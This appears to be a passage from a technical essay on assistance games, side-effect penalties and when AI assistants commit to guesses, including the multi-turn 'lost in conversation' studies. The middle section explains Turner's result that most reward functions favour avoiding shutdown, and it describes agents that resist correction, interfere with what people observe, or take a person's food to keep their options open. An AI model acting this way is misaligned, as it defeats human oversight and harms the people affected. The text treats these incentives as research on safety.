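POP's guarantee covers every order that a finished plan allows, and POP can't miss any because they follow from the problem description. An assistant's guarantee, however, covers only the reward functions that it or its designers thought of.

Suppose the pie robot's list contains two candidates, apple and cherry. Making butter dough is the best first step for both, so it is a reward-robust action. But if the owner can't eat butter, the dough is wrong for either pie. Asking about the filling doesn't help, because the owner can truthfully answer "apple" without mentioning butter. If the list also allowed for an owner who can't eat butter, there would be four candidates, and the choice of dough would be reward-dependent.

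Agents may be less likely to stop for a missing constraint than for a missing goal. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed different parts of agents' instructions. When part of the goal was missing, many runs didn't finish, and in some the agent paused to ask for information. When a constraint was missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions, but every completed run failed the check for that constraint.

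In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) propose that an agent treat anything it doesn't have permission to change as forbidden. Their example is a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. It knows that it may change some features of the building, such as its own position, and that others are off limits. It doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, three boxes and some of the doors. The fastest route would dirty the carpet. Slower routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box.

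Asking about every feature would be tedious for the user, so the program first works out which ones could matter. It finds the best route with everything allowed, which crosses the carpet. It then forbids the carpet and finds the next best route, which moves the first box and opens a door. It keeps forbidding combinations of these features until no new ones appear. Only the carpet, two boxes and one door turn out to be worth asking about. The robot would leave the third box alone whatever the user said about the others.

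If the robot can ask about only some of the relevant features, it uses minimax regret to choose which ones. Suppose a pie with an oil crust, which the robot knows is acceptable, is worth 6. A butter crust would raise that to 9, and baking in the owner's best dish would raise it to 7. The robot asks about butter, because it could miss a gain of 3 by asking only about the dish but a gain of just 1 by asking only about butter.

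A badly chosen question may make this robot miss a better plan, but it can't make the robot unsafe, because the robot still avoids whatever the user hasn't allowed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a follow-up by the same researchers, considers a robot that starts with no permitted route. The robot chooses its questions to minimize the expected number needed to find a permitted route or prove that none exists.

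This approach would keep the pie robot from using butter without permission, but only if its description of the kitchen includes butter as a feature. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses the harder case of an agent that is unaware of a side effect, such as dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. It proposes learning from the user's feedback, which may come only after the first rug is dirty, or changing the environment so that the problem doesn't arise.

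Another remedy is to let the list grow. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to keep a set of possible goals in ordinary language, each with a probability, and to revise the set during a conversation. In three text-based settings, this matched people's preferences better than relying on the conversation alone. A language model could also use general knowledge to suggest that someone can't eat dairy, even if nobody had listed that possibility. This makes omissions less likely, but it offers no guarantee like POP's.

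*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection. Assistance games assume that the person has a true reward function and that the agent doesn't know which one it is. If some of the person's values can't be compared on a single scale, no such function exists, so the agent's list of candidates can't include it. This matters little for pies, but it could matter for an assistant that has to weigh an elderly person's safety against their independence.

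### When the agent can affect the answer

A planner can't hurry or prevent the arrival of a constraint, but an assistant can affect what it hears from a person and when. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent with this influence may resist correction or go so far away that people can't easily reach it.

Turner's thesis gives a mathematical reason for concern. In a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle permanently into one of three other states. If the four final states receive independent random rewards from the same distribution, being off is best a quarter of the time. An agent that cares only about its final state therefore stays on the other three quarters of the time.

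This result counts possible reward functions but doesn't show which one an agent would pursue after training. Turner does extend it to a wide range of agents that don't choose optimally.

An assistance game should reduce the problem, because an agent unsure of the reward benefits from learning what the person wants, but the agent can learn this in bad ways. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant may have an incentive to interfere with what the person can observe, so that it can learn their preferences from how they act. That incentive disappears if the person acts optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly. The assistant can have another incentive to interfere if the person is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones, as real people do.

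Preferences may also change in response to what the assistant does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) guarantees good performance with a person whose preferences vary from round to round, but only if the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. It also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn without this restriction.

### Stopping other people to protect future tasks

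An agent can also keep its options open by interfering with what people do. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward for remaining able to reach any state that a later task might require. If the agent needs *n* steps to reach a state, that state contributes *γ*^*n*, where *γ* is the discount factor. Because a later task might involve a vase or some food, this reward gives the agent a reason to walk around the vase, but also a reason to take the food away from a person who is about to eat it.

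To see why, suppose the only possible future goals are "the food is on the plate" and "the person has eaten the food", each equally likely, and *γ* is 0.9. While the food is on the plate, the agent can achieve the first goal in no steps and the second in one, for an average of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Once the person has eaten it, only the second goal is achievable, and the average is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

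Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent departs from a default course of action for some reason other than its current task. To prevent it, they compare the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed the default, such as doing nothing. If the two agents would need *n* and *n′* steps to reach a goal, and nothing happens by chance, that goal contributes

min(*γ*^*n*, *γ*^*n′*).

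If the second agent does nothing, the person eats the food, so the first goal contributes 0 whatever the real agent does. Taking the food away now scores (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, and leaving it alone scores 0.5.

They tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. The agent can go straight to its goal or take a longer path and move the dish off the belt. Three other small worlds tested for side effects: breaking a vase, pushing a box into a corner, and getting boxes stuck while collecting coins. Krakovna and colleagues compared their method with no added reward and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. These are average numbers of unwanted events per episode:

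| Added reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks with default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Future tasks with default, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Comparing the agent with the default removed almost all the interference and caused no extra side effects. The reward for returning to the start had no effect in the last two worlds, because the agent can't complete its task there without doing something irreversible and so had no reason to avoid further irreversible actions. The exact method ran out of memory on a larger world with three boxes and three coins. The neural network handled that world but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared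 with three without the added reward.

The proof that the method avoids interference covers only environments without chance events. Someone also has to choose the default, and the starting point of the comparison matters. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the program compares each step with doing nothing from that moment on, then once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the default and the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with one that has done nothing since the beginning.

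With inaction as the default, this added reward also gives the agent no reason to prevent harm that would have happened without the agent. That is right for the sushi but not for a fire in the kitchen, so the agent's main task would have to include dealing with the fire.

### Whose options stay open

POWER and the future-task reward both measure what the agent can still do, and preserving that may limit what people can do. While the pie robot waits for its owner's answer, it could keep the oven hot and set both fruits aside. It could then make either pie quickly, but the owner's daughter couldn't bake bread or eat the cherries. An agent rewarded for remaining able to restore a file has a similar incentive to stop its user from editing it.

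Counting options can also miss the loss of a particular one. This can happen with empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. Krakovna and colleagues point out that maximizing empowerment would encourage interference, and that penalizing reductions in it would miss cases where the agent destroys one option and gains another. If the robot threw away the cherries and bought plums, it could still make two kinds of pie, but not the cherry pie its owner might want.

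In an assistance game, the robot avoids some of these conflicts because it values options by what people would gain from them. Suppose keeping the oven hot would finish the pie 15 minutes sooner, which is worth 0.25 at the earlier rate of 1 per hour. If there is a 0.2 probability that the daughter wants to bake bread, and the bread would be worth 2, keeping the oven loses 0.4 on average, so the robot should let her use it. But if the robot's candidate reward functions include only pies, it gives the bread no value and keeps the oven.

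Designers could instead have the agent protect the person's options, and the next section describes training methods based on the person's empowerment. Designers would still have to decide whose options count, because a robot that protects only its owner's options could still take the oven from the daughter.

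## Whether learned agents keep decisions open

While POP is planning, its agenda shows which conditions still need a supplier. A learned agent usually has no such list. Its neural network turns the history so far into the next action, and the agent leaves a choice open only if training has led it to take some other action instead. Whether it postpones the right choices depends on what its designers built into the network and what they rewarded.

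### Searching with a belief about the goal

The Minecraft task has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The person and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. At each step, each can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Only the person sees the target house. Every correct placement or removal earns both of them 1 point, and every incorrect one loses them 1 point.

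This reward already favours placing blocks that many of the plausible houses share. If a block belongs at a location with probability *p*, placing it there earns 2*p* − 1 points on average. A block that belongs there in 95% of the plausible houses is worth 0.9 points, and one that does in 30% of them is worth −0.4. An agent that estimates these probabilities well will place the first block now and leave the second for later, without needing a rule to start with shared blocks.

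Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly according to the rewards it receives. The agent had to learn to infer which house the person wanted and to build it at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Early in training, the clearest pattern in those rewards was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the agent learned to build almost nothing. It hardly built more once the person's actions had revealed a good part of the house, so it wasn't waiting for information, even though its behaviour looked like extreme postponement.

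AssistanceZero separates the two problems. Its network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- for each location, a probability for every type of block that the finished house might have there
- a prediction of the person's next action
- a preference among the assistant's own actions
- an estimate of the total reward still to come

A tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It picks an action for the assistant, samples the person's action from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and runs the network again. It scores each imagined step by averaging the reward over the predicted blocks. After many such simulations, the assistant tends to take the action that the search tried most often. Training moves the predictions towards the real house and the person's real actions, and makes the network more likely to choose the actions that the search chose.

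Running the network again at each imagined step lets the search cover futures in which the assistant knows more than it does now, so the search can favor postponing a choice. If the person is likely to start the roof soon, the search can rate building elsewhere and copying the roof's pattern later above guessing the pattern. The averaging rule from Fern and colleagues couldn't do this, because it was based on the assumption that all uncertainty would disappear after the next step.

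AssistanceZero's network has no explicit constraints like MOLGEN's. A planner with such constraints might record that all the walls must have the same height. The network makes a separate prediction for each location, and the connection between the walls appears only in how the predictions change together. In one recorded game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

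Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on 1,000 games, using houses that hadn't appeared in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
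| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that the assistant doesn't need to search while it plays. By the end of training, the network has already learned whatever the search contributed. But the assistant does need memory. In a separate test, it built 25.2% of the house with a network that remembers earlier steps and −0.6% with one that doesn't, meaning that without memory its mistakes slightly outweighed its help. So the nearest thing this agent has to an agenda is a memory of what the person has done, combined with a changing forecast of the house. An observer can see which parts of the forecast are uncertain, but the forecast doesn't record that the assistant has put off the roof or what it is waiting for.

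Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants by imitation, as developers train code-completion tools and the early versions of chatbots. With a more realistic simulated person, the imitators built 2% to 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%. Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with an imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the imitator at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

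None of these measurements shows whether AssistanceZero does goal-independent work first. Digging a foundation requires little knowledge of the house, but in the recorded example the assistant starts digging only after the person has outlined the foundation. A wrong block loses a point, but breaking it earns the point back, so a wrong guess mainly wastes two actions. The walls that were too high suggest that the assistant sometimes builds on a guess and lets the person correct it. This is sensible in Minecraft but would be a bad approach in a kitchen, where some mistakes can't be undone.

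### When the belief rests on the wrong model of a person

An assistant can consider several possible goals and still commit to the wrong one if it misreads the person's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders for training assistants. The models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real people poorly and produced the worst assistants. The most useful models combined imitation of recorded players with some search.

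*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a case where the robot's first move is reward-robust but its next one is a mistake. The person places a block, and the robot puts another on top, which fits both shapes the person might want. Shape A now needs a block at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.25. The person puts a block at the side, which is the only sensible move. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so it expects someone who wanted B to make the same move half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A rises to

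0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4.

B still looks more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have completed B at the side. If the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, the person cannot get A.

The robot avoids this if it expects the person to choose informative moves. Someone who wanted B would put a block on top, because that move can't be mistaken for a step towards A. A block at the side therefore means A, and the robot can identify the goal after one move. The two robots have the same candidate goals and starting probabilities, and differ only in their assumptions about how people choose actions.

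### Training an assistant to stop

Another approach gives the assistant no belief about the goal. Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer. Their method, Empower, starts from code that people have written. A language model estimates how likely each next piece of text is, given everything before it. The assistant then learns to continue the text only as far as the combined probability of those pieces stays above a threshold.

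Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The combined probability is 0.77 after three pieces and 0.31 after four. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop. In a pie recipe, it might write the steps for the dough and stop before naming the fruit.

The method is named after empowerment, which here means the influence that the person's choices have on what happens. Where the text is predictable, the person has little to decide, so an assistant that writes it brings them sooner to a choice that matters. The assistant needs no list of candidate reward functions, and nobody has to rate its suggestions during training.

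In a study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often. With simulated programmers working on difficult problems, it raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation, nearly tripling it.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) presented an earlier version of the idea. Its agent learned to estimate how strongly a person's actions influence later states, and was rewarded for increasing that influence. The method worked in simple simulated worlds and in the cooking game Overcooked. Predictability is much easier than influence to estimate from a large collection of text, which made the approach practical for language models.

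However, predictability is only a proxy for what the assistant needs to know. Most pie recipes use butter, so butter is predictable, but it is the wrong choice for an owner who can't eat it. A variable name may be hard to predict even though the programmer doesn't care what it is. Empower finds actions that most people would take. These are often reward-robust too, but they can be wrong for someone with unusual wishes.

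### Language models that write down dependencies

A language model can also write an explicit plan, which provides some of the records that a trained network lacks. In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023), Kim and colleagues had a model list the steps of a task and the earlier steps each one depends on. To find how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's, the model plans two searches, with no order between them, and a calculation that uses placeholders for their results. A separate program runs each step as soon as its inputs are available.

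This is a partial-order plan with run-time variables. Kim and colleagues compared it with ReAct, in which the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last. The plans with dependencies were up to 3.7 times faster and up to about 9% more accurate. *Plan-over-Graph* (2025) trains models for larger problems of this kind. The model first turns a written task into a graph of subtasks, then plans which ones to run in parallel.

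The dependencies look like causal links but lack POP's guarantee. POP adds an ordering after checking every action for threats. A language model lists dependencies without this check, so if it omits one, such as when a step overwrites a file another step needs, the program may run the steps in the wrong order. These plans also leave only the order of the steps open. They start from a complete request, so they provide little evidence of what a model does with an incomplete one.

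### Answering before the request is complete

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied incomplete requests in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one example, a user asks how long Jay will need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting may give 3 hours, but the correct answer is 5.

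A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. Whenever the model gave a full answer, a program checked it, and the conversation continued until an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. An early wrong answer carried no direct penalty, because the model could still correct it.

When instructions were split across a conversation, the scores of 15 models fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models kept 95% of their original performance when they received the same pieces all at once as a list, so splitting the instructions hadn't removed much information. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went.

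On the programming and maths tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. On the other four tasks, models usually answered in their first message, so early and late answers could not be compared.

These figures alone don't prove that early answers cause the failures. Models may answer at different times on easy and hard problems, and three of the 15 models did worse when they first answered in the last fifth of the conversation than in the fifth before it. In a more convincing experiment by Laban and colleagues, the user repeated every piece in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, up from 59.1, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The final message contained everything the model needed, so something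 in the earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

The likely cause is the model's own earlier answers. Correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than programs written from complete instructions, which suggests that the models kept adding to old attempts instead of starting over. When POP finds a bad choice, it deletes that choice and everything that depended on it, but a chatbot's first answer stays in the conversation, and the model reads it again before each reply. An early decision can therefore become hard to undo even if no one has acted on it.

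### Newer models

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated four of the six tasks with newer models and revealed the pieces in a natural order instead of a shuffled one. The problem persisted despite greater ability and more reasoning. GPT-5.2 averaged more than 90% with complete instructions and 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

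They may no longer be typical of the best models, though. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, still found lower accuracy when a question was spread over several messages, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. Some of the other systems found the evidence they needed but failed to use it as the conversation went on.

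Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from earlier failures. The main model receives only this request. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%, recovering more than half of its loss.

The mediator separates working out what the person wants from doing the work, a separation that Shah criticized in the pie example. This doesn't hurt its results here because the tests don't reward work done before the request is complete. On a task where some work would be useful whatever the person wanted, like making the pie dough, a mediator that waited for the complete request before starting would waste the waiting time.

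### Why ratings of single replies favour guessing

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of individual replies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this discourages a model from hedging or admitting that it is unsure of the goal. Liu and colleagues call guessing early a rational response to training that rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies.

Suppose someone asks for a pie recipe without naming a fruit. As before, the right pie is worth 10 to them, the wrong one is worth 2, and the probability that they want apple is 0.6. A complete apple recipe gets an average rating of 6.8. A reply that gives only the dough and leaves the filling for later might get a 4, because it isn't a complete pie recipe. In the next message, the person mentions cherries, and the assistant can finish a recipe worth 10. A model trained on ratings of the first reply learns to write the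 apple recipe, but it would learn to begin with the dough if the whole conversation were rated.

In the delayed specification game, this corresponds to a discount rate of zero. The average reward of the current state still counts, but the formula no longer includes POWER, which measures how well the agent can expect to do once it learns the true reward function. A model trained this way has no reason to wait, even when it is uncertain about what a person wants.

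This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it by training the same model both ways. Early guessing could also come from pretraining text, since people rarely publish partial answers.

### Training a model to wait

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) showed that training can recover most of the loss. Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about what the particular user means. In these tests, however, the complete conversation contains the same information as the original instruction.

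The method has two stages. In the first, models learn from conversations in which the assistant holds back until the last piece of the problem has arrived. Early replies are general, and later ones name what is still missing. The wording varies so that the models don't just memorize a phrase. After this stage, the models held back too much, like a planner that postpones every choice.

The second stage corrects this by using the model as its own teacher. One copy receives the whole problem as a list, and the other receives it piece by piece and writes its own replies along the way. Training adjusts the second copy to match, word by word, the final answer the first copy would have written. It compares the copies only on the final answer, when both have the same information.

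Chen and colleagues trained five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters on school maths problems. When a problem came in pieces, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message performance and used up to a third less text. With a little further training, they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and on calls to other programs. So small models can learn to avoid early commitment when they are rewarded for it.

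However, the agents learned only to wait, not to make progress in the meantime. The training conversations contain replies that hold back or name missing information, but no partial solutions. A pie-making robot trained this way would wait to learn the filling before making the dough, because no example taught it that some of the work was already safe to do.

Chen and colleagues also had a label for exactly when each training problem became complete, which real conversations lack. A model might learn a shortcut, such as waiting for about five messages, and do well without representing what is missing. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a test designed to rule this out. It uses 423 conversations, labeled after every user message as answerable or not yet answerable. In 21% of them the request is complete early, so counting messages doesn't give the right answer. The test is meant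 to show whether a signal inside the model tracks this label.

Such a signal would be the closest thing in a language model to POP's check for an empty agenda. It would be much less informative than an agenda, because it would show that something was missing but not which parts of the work depended on it. A model might also answer despite having the signal.

### Assistance games as a way to train

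Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest, but have not yet tried, training language models with assistance games. One model would play a person with a hidden task, the assistant would exchange messages with it, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have an incentive to keep its options open early on.

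Shah likes assistance games as a description of how a system should behave once people are using it, but doubts that they offer much guidance on how to train one. People usually take no part while a large network trains, although a simulated person might fill the gap. More fundamentally, Shah objects that deep learning searches for a program that does well on the training examples, and many different programs do. Some keep track of several possible goals and narrow them down as a person acts. Others behave the same way on those examples without doing this, and may behave differently elsewhere. Designers can reward a learned program's behaviour, but they don't know how to specify its reasoning.

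This objection applies less to AssistanceZero, because its designers built in a forecast of the goal and trained that forecast against the real house. But the assistant plays just as well with the search switched off, using only its learned preferences. So we can't tell from good play whether it is weighing several possible houses or following habits that worked in training.

Mathematical guarantees exist for a simpler kind of learning. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a repeated game in which a person sees their current preference each round and takes one action. The assistant sees only that action and responds with one of its own. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies, so trying them all is impractical.

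The paper gives efficient learning methods for both players. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The total shortfall grows roughly as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds, on a scale where the highest reward is 1. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as √*T*, or 0.01 per round after the same number of rounds. No efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

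For this to work, the person has to cooperate by changing strategy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. Real people may not do that. The assistant also learns after each round how good the result was, but a pie robot can't get that feedback from an owner who is at the office. And because the assistant acts exactly once per round, right after the person, it can't make the dough and wait. The guarantees cover learning what a person's actions mean, but the game doesn't include the decision about when to commit.
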